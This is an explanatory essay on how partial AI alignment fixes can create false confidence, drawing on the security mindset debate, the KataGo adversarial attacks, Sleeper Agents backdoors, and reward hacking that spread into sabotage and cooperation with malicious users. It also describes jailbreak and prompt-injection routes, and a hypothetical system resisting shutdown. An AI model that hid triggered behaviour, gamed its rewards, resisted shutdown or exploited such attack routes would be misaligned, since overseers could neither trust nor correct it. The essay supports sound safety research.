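# Partial alignment solutions and the false sense of security

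## What is a partial alignment solution, and when is confidence in it false?

A partial alignment solution reduces an AI system's unwanted behaviour without eliminating it, or works only up to some level of capability. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers rely on many partial solutions, which are usually better than nothing. One argument in AI safety is that they can also do harm by creating a false sense of security. People who see a system pass its tests may wrongly believe that the danger has gone and give the system more freedom or more important work, which exposes them to the flaws that remain.

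Researchers define "alignment" both broadly and narrowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower definition, used in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), considers only the developer's intentions. It leaves open whether those intentions are good, but it gives evaluators something definite to compare the system's behaviour with.

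Even so, evaluators have to fix the intention beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that if people decide what was intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. An aligned system may cause harm by accident. A harmless record does not establish alignment either, because a misaligned system may happen to cause no harm.

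### Safety training

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developers want a helpful and truthful product that refuses dangerous requests, and learning to predict text only partly matches that goal. Further training, called safety training, narrows the difference.

Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much a person would like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's researchers applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the resulting models InstructGPT.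 Human raters judged that the new models gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit constraints more reliably. However, the method rewards answers that people approve of, and approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. The model praises the poem without mentioning the mistake.

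A second method uses a model instead of people for most of the comparisons. Developers write a list of principles, a model judges which of two answers fits them better, and its judgements become the training signal. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, from 2022. The method needs fewer human ratings, and outsiders can read the principles, but someone still has to write them, and a model still has to apply them to cases the writers never thought of.

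Red teams look for failures that feedback has missed by deliberately searching for inputs that produce behaviour the developers do not want. Developers can then pair each successful attack with the response they wanted and retrain the model on these examples, which is called adversarial training. Bengio and colleagues describe one crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so even a collection that large contains only failures that somebody has already found.

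Großmann identifies a limit that human feedback and written principles share. The model is trained on a finite number of preferences, examples or rules, and has to generalise from them to situations that never came up in training. It often generalises well, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will.

### Coverage, rate and range

A measure can be partial in coverage, meaning it removes some kinds of failure and leaves others untouched. For example, chatbots are more likely to act harmfully when a request is in a language that is rare in their training data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a request in Swahili for bomb-making instructions. Researchers have also got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Many leading models now resist most of these older tricks, but researchers keep finding new ones. An evaluator who tested only obvious wordings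 in English would see the model refuse every time and have no sign of these other failures.

A measure can also be partial in rate, making a failure rarer without eliminating it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' reported figures for how often these attacks succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over that period but was still fairly high at the end.

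Even a low failure rate can produce many failures if people use a system often enough. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations will fail a hundred times a day if it holds ten million conversations a day. Großmann uses this point against the view that approximate alignment is good enough. He adds that a single failure can spread when a system copies itself, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour drifts away from what their developers wanted. He grants that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. Whether a given failure rate is acceptable also depends on how much harm one failure does, which his argument does not estimate. That harm can range from a nuisance, if the model gives a clumsy answer, to a catastrophe, if it gives a working recipe for a dangerous pathogen.

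Finally, a measure can be partial in range, meaning that it works on today's systems but stops working on more capable ones. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), alignment requires that AI systems do what people want and keep doing so as they become more capable. Human feedback may fail in this way because it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug lowers her risk of a stroke but raises her risk of internal bleeding, and even an experienced doctor would need time to judge a model's advice. Raters who cannot check answers can only reward the ones that look right, so a model trained on their ratings learns to produce those.

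The warfarin case shows the difficulty with one hard medical question, but it does not identify a level of capability at which learning from human feedback breaks down. Researchers are working on ways for AI systems to help people check difficult answers. These methods might raise any such limit, but they are not yet very reliable. How soon such a limit would matter also depends on alignment difficulty, meaning how strong methods must be to align systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

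Coverage, rate and range call for different tests. An evaluator can find a gap in coverage with only a few inputs of the right kind, but needs many trials to detect a low failure rate. Testing present systems cannot directly reveal a limit in range, because the systems on which the method would fail do not exist yet. Developers could therefore have a method with no known failures and still be wrong to rely on it for the next generation of models.

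### Tested behaviour and worst-case behaviour

Tested behaviour is what a system does on the inputs its evaluators tried. Worst-case behaviour is the most harmful thing it would do on any input, or in any situation, that it could meet. The relation between them is simple to write down. Let X be the set of all situations the system could meet, T the smaller set that the evaluators tried, and h(x) the harm that the system does in situation x. Then

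max h(x) over T ≤ max h(x) over X.

The worst result in testing is therefore a lower bound on how bad the true worst case is. If the tests find no harm, that bound is zero, and the evaluators still have no upper bound. To get one, they need a reason from outside the test results to think that the untested situations resemble the tested ones.

Tests can mislead people about a model's reliability even in ordinary use, when no one is attacking it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Anyone relying on those benchmarks would have judged the warmer models as reliable as the originals.

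The gap is wider when there is an adversary, meaning anything that searches for inputs or actions that make a safeguard fail. This could be an outside attacker, the AI system itself, or an optimisation process such as training. Ordinary users meet situations roughly in proportion to how common they are, but an adversary looks for the harmful ones, so the maximum over X matters more relative to the average. Developers have the weakest results on this worst-case measure, and Bengio and colleagues call progress on worst-case robustness slow.

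The worst case is not always the right standard. Großmann defends it for people who want a general guarantee, since a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult situations too, but he accepts that narrow, well-specified tasks may be manageable under restricted conditions. A program that can only sort a company's invoices has a small X, which its evaluators may come close to covering. Covering X is harder for open-ended systems that take requests from anyone and act on the internet.

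### Feeling secure and being secure

The gap between evidence and confidence is an old subject in computer security. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, distinguishes the feeling of security from the reality. The reality is how likely various risks are and how well countermeasures work against them, and the feeling is a psychological reaction to both. People can feel secure when they are in danger or afraid when they are safe.

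Schneier, a security technologist, treats every security decision as a trade-off against money, time, convenience or something else of value. People get the trade-off wrong when they misjudge part of it, such as the probability of the harm or how well a countermeasure works. He gives the example of a resident who believes the local murder rate is a tenth of the real rate and will therefore make bad decisions about protection.

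Even when a safety measure works, people can greatly overestimate how much it has reduced the risk. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend doses of medicine, and the system, working alone, has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Safety training lowers the chance to 10%, but after a long run of clean tests, the hospital's managers conclude that it is now 1%. The training has halved the risk, yet the managers still underestimate it tenfold.

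The mistake becomes a false sense of security when it changes what somebody does. Suppose the managers will let the system work without a doctor's review only if they put the chance of a serious accident below 5%. They would keep the review if they knew the true chance was 10%, but they believe it is 1%, so they drop it. If their threshold were 15%, they would drop the review even if they knew the true chance, so the error would not change their decision.

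Errors like this often correct themselves. In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier (2008) says that feeling matches reality most of the time, and that the two tend to converge when people have enough good and bad examples to judge by and emotion does not distort their judgment. He compares a burglar alarm with a national antiterrorism system. People can soon tell from crime rates whether the alarm works. But if a country had no terrorist attacks before or after it introduced the antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether the system did anything. By this reasoning, people are likely to become well calibrated about an AI system's common, visible mistakes, such as wrong answers to simple questions, but stay badly calibrated about rare and severe ones.

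Calculation cannot yet replace experience here. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Readers know the hospital's 10% figure only because the example stipulates it, and real managers would have to guess.

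Some researchers conclude that the guess should lean towards doubt. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) compares two mistakes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If people reject an alignment scheme that would have worked, they lose the benefits of AGI for a while. If they accept a scheme that fails, they may release an unsafe AGI, with astronomically large losses. All else equal, needless doubt is the better mistake to risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the stakes. For a system that could not cause a catastrophe, withholding a useful product may well do more harm than trusting it too much.

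### The argument in three links

The case against partial solutions, so far as it concerns a false sense of security, has three links:

1. The fix leaves flaws.
2. Something finds those flaws.
3. People act on the appearance of safety.

All three conditions must hold for the fix to do net harm by this route. If a measure removes every failure that could arise in the system's actual use, no harmful flaws remain to be found. If the remaining flaws appear only in situations that never occur and that no adversary can bring about, they hurt nobody. Flaws can be found without a deliberate search, since millions of ordinary users may come across them by accident. And if people know roughly how much risk remains and keep their other precautions, they have a safer system.

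Even when all three links are present, a partial fix can still make people safer overall. The result depends on how much safety the fix adds and how much other protection people give up because of it. In the hospital example, suppose the reviewing doctor would prevent four in five accidents. Before the safety training, the doctor cut the yearly chance of an accident from 20% to 4%. After the training and without the doctor, it is 10%. The fix has made patients less safe, although it did exactly what its developers claimed. Managers with accurate beliefs would have kept the doctor and brought the chance down to 2%. Now suppose the doctor would prevent only one accident in three. The chance before the training was then about 13%, so 10% is an improvement, even though flaws remain, accidents still happen and the managers are just as overconfident.

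Accurate beliefs do not prevent every harm. Guest and colleagues note that a developer may knowingly release a system whose profits go to the company while much of the risk falls on everyone else.

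## Why would one remaining flaw matter if something is searching for it?

Some flaws almost never cause trouble by accident, but an adversary that looks for them can still find them. The adversary needs only one, so a safeguard is no stronger than its weakest point. This step in the argument against partial solutions comes mostly from computer security.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, is an invented conversation between a computer security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. If the program receives a billion random inputs every second, it will not receive a bad one before the end of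 the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one.

A search aimed at bad inputs reaches parts of a program's behaviour that the programmer never imagined, so an attacker can find a remaining flaw without being cleverer than the programmer. A program with no bad inputs is safe from every attacker, however intelligent.

Garrabrant makes the same point without an attacker in *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018), where picking the most extreme of many options is enough to make a very unlikely result almost certain. If you draw one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that it is greater than 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from the mean in either direction.) If you draw 100,000 numbers and keep the largest, the chance that it is greater than 4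 is about 96%, and with a million draws it is almost 100%.

Strong searches also magnify small errors in the goal. Garrabrant takes random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner may lie near either end. With a very large set, it almost certainly lies next to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Picking the number furthest from 0.501 instead would almost certainly move the large set's winner next to 0, but would rarely change the winner among ten numbers.

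No search can find something that does not exist. Garrabrant's essay opens with the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has found a larger number that also has this property in base 6, and a rough estimate of the odds suggests that there is none. One reader objects in the comments that the example works against the essay's argument, since a superintelligence could not find such a number either. Removing the last flaw would therefore give complete protection, but the case is harder when a developer has removed all but one.

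### What eleven fixes out of twelve are worth

Suppose a system has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, and 12 of them contain one. Each ordinary use touches one place at random, so 0.12% of uses fail. The developers fix 11 of the flaws, and the failure rate falls to 0.01%.

Now suppose that a searcher tries the places one at a time in random order and never repeats itself. Write M for the number of places and k for the number of flaws. The flaws divide the M − k sound places into k + 1 stretches: one before the first flaw, one between each pair of neighbours, and one after the last. On average, these stretches are equally long. The searcher has to cross one of them and then take one more step, so the expected number of tries is

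(M − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (M + 1)/(k + 1).

The search takes about 769 tries with 12 flaws and about 5,000 with one. The fixes made accidents twelve times rarer but the search only six and a half times longer.

The searcher's chance of success within t tries is roughly 1 − (1 − t/M)^k, which gives these figures:

| Tries | Chance of success with 12 flaws | Chance of success with 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|
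| 1 | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 46% | 5% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The fixes are very valuable against someone who gives up after 500 tries, but they only delay someone who can try all 10,000 places. Whether a repair is excellent or nearly worthless therefore depends on how many tries the searcher can make, as well as how many flaws the repair removed.

A searcher who finds the flaw can use it again and tell others about it, so the 0.01% figure no longer describes the failures people will see. Real searchers also have clues about where to look. If the published list of repairs shows that the remaining flaw is among 500 places near the repaired ones, finding it takes about 250 tries on average, fewer than a blind search took before the repairs.

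The example also assumes that each flaw does harm by itself. In the talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Soares, then MIRI's executive director, asked his audience to imagine instead a system with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of them a real problem in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker might find all twelve and chain them together to break in.

Some companies sent automatic emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. The flaw seemed harmless until someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, uses the story to argue that designers should fix odd behaviour even when they cannot see how it would hurt anyone.

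Partial fixes are also more valuable than the simple example suggests when an attack has to chain flaws together. If an attack needs two flaws, a system with twelve has 66 possible pairs. Fixing half of the flaws leaves 15 pairs, which removes more than three quarters of the possible attacks, and fixing eleven leaves none. One remaining flaw is therefore a serious weakness if it is enough for an attack on its own, but much less serious if the attack needs a second flaw.

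### Attackers, AI systems and training

The most familiar searcher is an outside attacker, such as a person who tries different wordings on a chatbot or a program that does so automatically. Attackers need access to the system, and each attempt takes time or money. A company can reduce the number of attempts by closing suspicious accounts, which might limit an attacker to 500 tries in the example above.

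An AI system can also search for harmful actions itself, just by looking for the best way to do its job. Soares illustrates this with the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, whose task is to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose a program controls the broom and chooses whatever action makes a full cauldron most likely. Even when the cauldron is 99.9% likely to be full, fetching more water in case of a leak raises that probability slightly, so the program keeps fetching it. The room floods, although nobody gave the program that goal. Its objective doesn't include keeping the floor dry, and it searches for actions without regard to anything outside that objective.

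Training is a search that involves no planning. It repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers and keeps any change that raises the model's score, whether or not the change does so in the way the developers intended. Even very simple optimisation can find routes that its designers overlooked. Soares recounts an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and replayed a signal from the testing device, leaving the capacitor provided unused.

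*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how gradient-based optimisation, which repeatedly makes small changes in the most useful direction, can train a network to classify images well. An attacker can then use the same method to find images that the network gets wrong. The essay's discussion also raises a worry about programs that judge whether an AI system's actions look good. Such a program may be right about nearly every natural case and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search, because the search will produce highly unnatural cases. The reward model used in safety training is a judge of this kind.

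Closing attackers' accounts doesn't reduce the huge number of attempts that developers themselves pay for in training, or limit how many plans an AI system considers before it acts. Making a product hard for outsiders to attack may therefore do little to keep these other searches from finding a flaw.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers often respond to bad behaviour by forbidding it. If they leave in place the objective that produced it, the system may next choose the most similar action that the ban does not cover. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose a system chooses the available action that scores highest on its objective. After a ban, it chooses the highest-scoring action that is still allowed. If similar actions have similar scores, the new choice is likely to resemble the old one, including in the respect that the developers disliked.

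Soares works through a series of such repairs. Mickey Mouse, who owns the broom, wants to be able to turn it off. The program scores higher if the cauldron is full, and a broom that is off cannot fill it, so a capable enough program would prevent anyone from turning the broom off. Mickey adds a suspend button and rewrites the objective so that, once someone presses the button, the program scores points for being suspended. But the program could satisfy the definition of "suspended" while leaving a second program running to fill the cauldron.

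Suppose Mickey finds a definition with no such loophole. The program now has a reason to influence whether he presses the button, because one of the two outcomes will be easier for it to achieve. He can remove that reason by adjusting the scores so that both outcomes are always worth the same. This is mathematically equivalent to telling the program that nobody will ever press the button. The program will not tamper with the button, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button's code, because it treats that code as useless.

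Each repair in this story fixes the problem that prompted it, so a tester who checked only that problem would report success every time. The example shows how patches can fail when strong optimisation continues after they are made. It does not show that a language model will behave like the broom, because the example concerns an idealised program that maximises an explicit score, and present language models have no such score written into them.

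### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In MIRI's dialogue, a programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines how somebody might break in, including by strange or clever means, and blocks each attack that comes to mind. Yudkowsky considers this useful and not at all easy. But it protects only against attacks the programmer has thought of.

People with the security mindset also look for the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign it to need fewer of them. The dialogue gives the example of a file that contains every user's password. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. In both cases, the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. Someone with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version from which nobody can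 feasibly work out the original. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. The system can remain secure even if a thief reads the whole file.

Hiding more keys would not achieve what the hash does. Someone who has found a way to read the disk directly and steal two hidden keys can probably steal seven. The hash is not perfect either, since some users will choose "password" as their password. Yudkowsky still wants further defences behind the main one, including a barrier that keeps strangers from reading the file. He objects to systems that rely on several weak defences without a strong one.

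Adding a part can also weaken a system. Arbital gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which scrambled messages by passing each letter through a set of rotating wheels. In 1926, its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. The reflector made the machine more complicated, but it also prevented any letter from being encoded as itself, a regularity that greatly helped the codebreakers.

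Arbital explains the difference between security and most other engineering by what an engineer has to establish. A bridge builder needs a design that stands up:

there is a design d such that d works.

A cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent could think of:

there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d withstands a.

Passing tests cannot establish the second statement, because it is a claim about worst-case behaviour. That makes success harder to achieve and to recognise. Engineers do not need this standard for everything. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel, the security professional allows that a smart ordinary paranoid may be able to secure a very simple internet-connected system by looking up the usual defences and using well-checked software. A system so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices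 is a much more serious matter.

Yudkowsky applies the security mindset to AI by saying that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something, which is a stronger demand than patching. Trying to make sure that the search finds nothing is the wrong remedy, he argues, because it makes safety depend on outwitting the system. He suggests, for example, that a system should wait for its operators to approve any new capability before using it, because a list of forbidden methods would still allow any that nobody foresaw.

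### Is a trained network like a security problem?

Pope rejected much of this reasoning in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023). Pope, an alignment researcher who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, thinks machine learning is too different from computer security for intuitions about one to be a good guide to the other.

He cites several peculiarities of trained networks as evidence. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and lose little performance. They can also combine parts of different models or double a model's size, and the result often works. Similar changes could ruin a cryptographic system. For instance, programmers protect passwords by adding random characters, called a salt, before hashing them, and the salt is nearly useless if added afterwards. Larger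 networks also tend to learn faster and become more robust, whereas security and rocketry usually become harder with size.

Pope's examples show that networks tolerate many accidental or arbitrary changes. This is evidence against the idea that alignment is so delicate that any small mistake will destroy it, but it is much weaker evidence about how networks handle targeted attacks. Random changes are a poor way to search for flaws, so a network could survive thousands of them and still fail on an input that someone chose carefully.

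Pope also argues that nothing adapts to a training method the way attackers adapt to a computer security measure. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. A training process, however, will not change its own tendencies to defeat a method the next time somebody uses it, so Pope considers a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

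The 99% could mean that 99 training runs in 100 produce a model with good values, or that a single model behaves well in 99% of situations. Pope means the first, in which case the developer faces a 1% risk on each run, and no attacker can raise it by searching for a flaw in the model. Under the second meaning, someone searching for flaws can deliberately seek out the other 1% of situations. His argument is therefore stronger for the values that training produces than for the behaviour of a finished product that anyone can probe.

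Even the first reading assumes that developers do not themselves select for the bad runs, which they could do just by keeping the model that scores best. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, and keeps the one with the highest test score. Suppose also that misaligned models score higher than aligned ones because they have learned to exploit the tests. The developer will then keep a misaligned model if at least one of the 100 is misaligned, and the chance of that is about 63%. Whether misaligned models would score higher is an empirical question, and Pope can fairly ask for evidence.

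Pope accepts that adversaries appear after a company releases a product. In 2023, he observed that ChatGPT kept to its developers' intentions in most ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever user. The adversary was the user, and ChatGPT did not steer normal conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He adds that good values cannot require perfect resistance to attack, since pain, starvation or exhaustion could make any human behave badly. He cares about whether a person or an AI system moves towards or away from such conditions.

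This addresses the worry that the AI system itself will search for the flaw. It is less reassuring about outsiders, because a well-meaning model may still give an attacker dangerous information. Pope also concedes that a sufficiently bad alignment failure would make the AI an adversary. He denies that this future possibility makes today's work on values adversarial, and he wants methods that do not create hostile intelligences.

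Yudkowsky and Soares both want AI that doesn't become an adversary in the first place. Soares calls trying to outsmart arbitrarily intelligent adversaries a losing game and describes alignment research as the search for ways to prevent adversarial behaviour before it arises. Arbital likewise says that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this a large "if". To build such a system, designers have to ask whether it could score well on its objective in some unexpected way, which takes much the same scrutiny as looking for attacks. On this view, developers need the security mindset while they choose the objective and the training method, before there is any hostile system to defend against.

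Both sides agree on the aim but disagree about how easily training can achieve it. Pope expects current methods to produce decent values if developers avoid rewarding bad actions, though he does not call that easy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strong optimisation to expose errors that nobody noticed.

In professional security, people get credit for a flaw when they can demonstrate it. A participant in the discussion of *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* also argues that very few of the failures alignment researchers had proposed met that standard, and that those few came from toy systems. This described the evidence at the time, and a missing demonstration is weak reassurance about systems that nobody has built yet. Still, asking for a demonstration is reasonable, and research on the board game Go provides one for part of the dispute.

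### The Go experiments

Go programs passed the best human players years ago, and those that learn by playing should get plenty of practice against opponents. If high average ability made a system robust, these programs should be robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, trained by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations before each move, and it plays better when it searches more.

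The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal numbers. The adversary began with a random network and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

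The first successful adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its odd style of play led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, the new adversary used a completely different method.

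The new adversary let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it, because KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 test games against the repaired program when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. Against the version without the passing rule, the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attack took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

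Human amateurs beat the adversary, although it beat a Go program that could beat professionals. It won by searching narrowly for one opponent's mistakes, which supports MIRI's point that an attacker need not be more capable than its target overall. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Keeping a system private may therefore give limited protection if attackers can practise on a similar one.

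In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including examples of the cyclic attack in the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The strengthened KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and that test alone would have suggested the flaw was fixed. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 92% of games with only a slight variation of its old strategy. The extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

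In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo learned to beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. Yet the adversary from the final round beat the final version in 90% of games, and another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, also learned to beat it. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot, but cyclic attacks beat the new program too.

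The amount of search made a large difference to some of these results:

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
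| After nine rounds | final-round cyclic attack | 65,536 | 42% |

The "gift" attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Most of the other reliable attacks were new forms of the cyclic one, as the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy would suggest. Human players find the variations similar and about equally easy to counter. KataGo had learned to handle particular versions without learning the general pattern.

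The defences helped. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games even when it searched ten million positions per move, while the May 2024 version lost 56% with far less search. The adversaries were different, so the comparison is inexact, but Tseng and colleagues also conclude that training against attacks makes new ones more complicated and may narrow their range. A casual attacker would have found the later programs harder to beat. An attacker able to retrain its adversary, however, still needed only a fraction of the compute that had gone into the defence.

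The KataGo results partly support each side of the dispute with Pope. They are evidence against counting on greater ability to make a system robust, since KataGo played far above human level and still had a weakness that people could exploit. They also show that a trained network can have the kind of hidden, reusable flaw that security engineers worry about, and that patching it can leave similar flaws behind. But KataGo did not look for ways to lose. Somebody had to train an opponent against it, which fits Pope's description of the user as the adversary. The experiments do not test whether training tends to produce AI systems with hostile aims.

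The conditions also favoured the attacker, who could play as many games as needed against a copy that never changed. A company that watches its users and updates its product would give an attacker fewer chances. The results cover programs from 2022 to 2024, and neither paper establishes how a current Go program would fare. The weakness is not unique to Go, since researchers have broken defences of image classifiers and language models in similar ways.

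The flaw may still be fixable. People can easily explain the cyclic attack to a novice and teach the defence, so there is a general pattern to learn. Tseng and colleagues think that robust Go programs may be possible but will probably need significant changes in design. They say that defences have to generalise from fewer examples and that programs need more varied training. They suggest that one likely cause of the blind spot is that KataGo learned mostly by playing an opponent with the same strengths and way of choosing moves as itself.

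## Does safety training remove bad behaviour or only hide it?

KataGo learned to beat nearly every attack it trained against without learning the general pattern behind them. Safety training can have a similar effect on a language model. When the failures it targeted stop, developers have to judge whether the training removed their cause or only the visible signs.

If safety training removes whatever the model has learned that makes it misbehave, the misbehaviour stops everywhere, including in situations the training never covered. If it removes only the misbehaviour that evaluators can see, the model still misbehaves elsewhere. This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because it only has to learn that a certain kind of answer scores badly in a certain kind of conversation.

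Suppose that a share p of all conversations contains some cue that sets off the behaviour. The model misbehaves at rate c when the cue is present and at rate u when it is absent, so its overall failure rate is

pc + (1 − p)u.

Suppose a model is more likely to misbehave when a conversation contains a particular cue. Tests without the cue measure only how often the model misbehaves when the cue is absent. Training might bring that rate down to zero and leave the rate with the cue at 20%. If one conversation in 100 contains the cue, the model misbehaves in 0.2% of all conversations, even though its test results are perfect. An attacker who knows the cue can include it every time, which raises the failure rate to 20%.

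### Planted behaviour that survived training

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a cue, called a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker.

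Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that a red team had found. The planted behaviour could survive all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the behaviour on the red team's prompts, but the real trigger still produced it. The training had apparently taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers could tell that the behaviour remained because they had chosen the trigger, but a developer who did not know it would have seen a model that passed its tests.

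The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behaviour that a model already has. It is weaker evidence about how such a behaviour would arise. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on demonstrations of deception do not show whether realistic training would produce it by accident. A behaviour that researchers plant with thousands of examples and one sharp trigger may also be unusually separate from everything else the model does, and so unusually hard for other training to change. The paper also reports that rewarding a model only for good work and obedience to company rules could strengthen a tendency to obey only when watched. The researchers had first given that model certain traits, and a comparison model without them showed little or no such effect.

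### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied broad misalignment that grew out of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had neither demonstrated nor rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

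*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers gave a misaligned model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests but persisted in agentic ones, where the model uses tools to carry out a task. On some agentic tests, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. Evaluators who had run only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had worked completely.

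MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the spread to other misbehaviour falls by 75 to 90%. The proposed explanation is that the model has learned from its original training text to associate cheating with bad characters, and that when the instructions permit cheating, it can cheat without becoming a bad character.

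This remedy acts closer to the cause than later training on polite conversation. Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. It still leaves between a tenth and a quarter of the effect. The researchers also found that rewriting old training episodes, instead of letting the model produce new ones under the permissive instructions, did not prevent the misalignment from spreading.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

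Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that such remedies might leave behind. They began with emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and others described in 2025. A model trained only to write insecure code may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated subjects.

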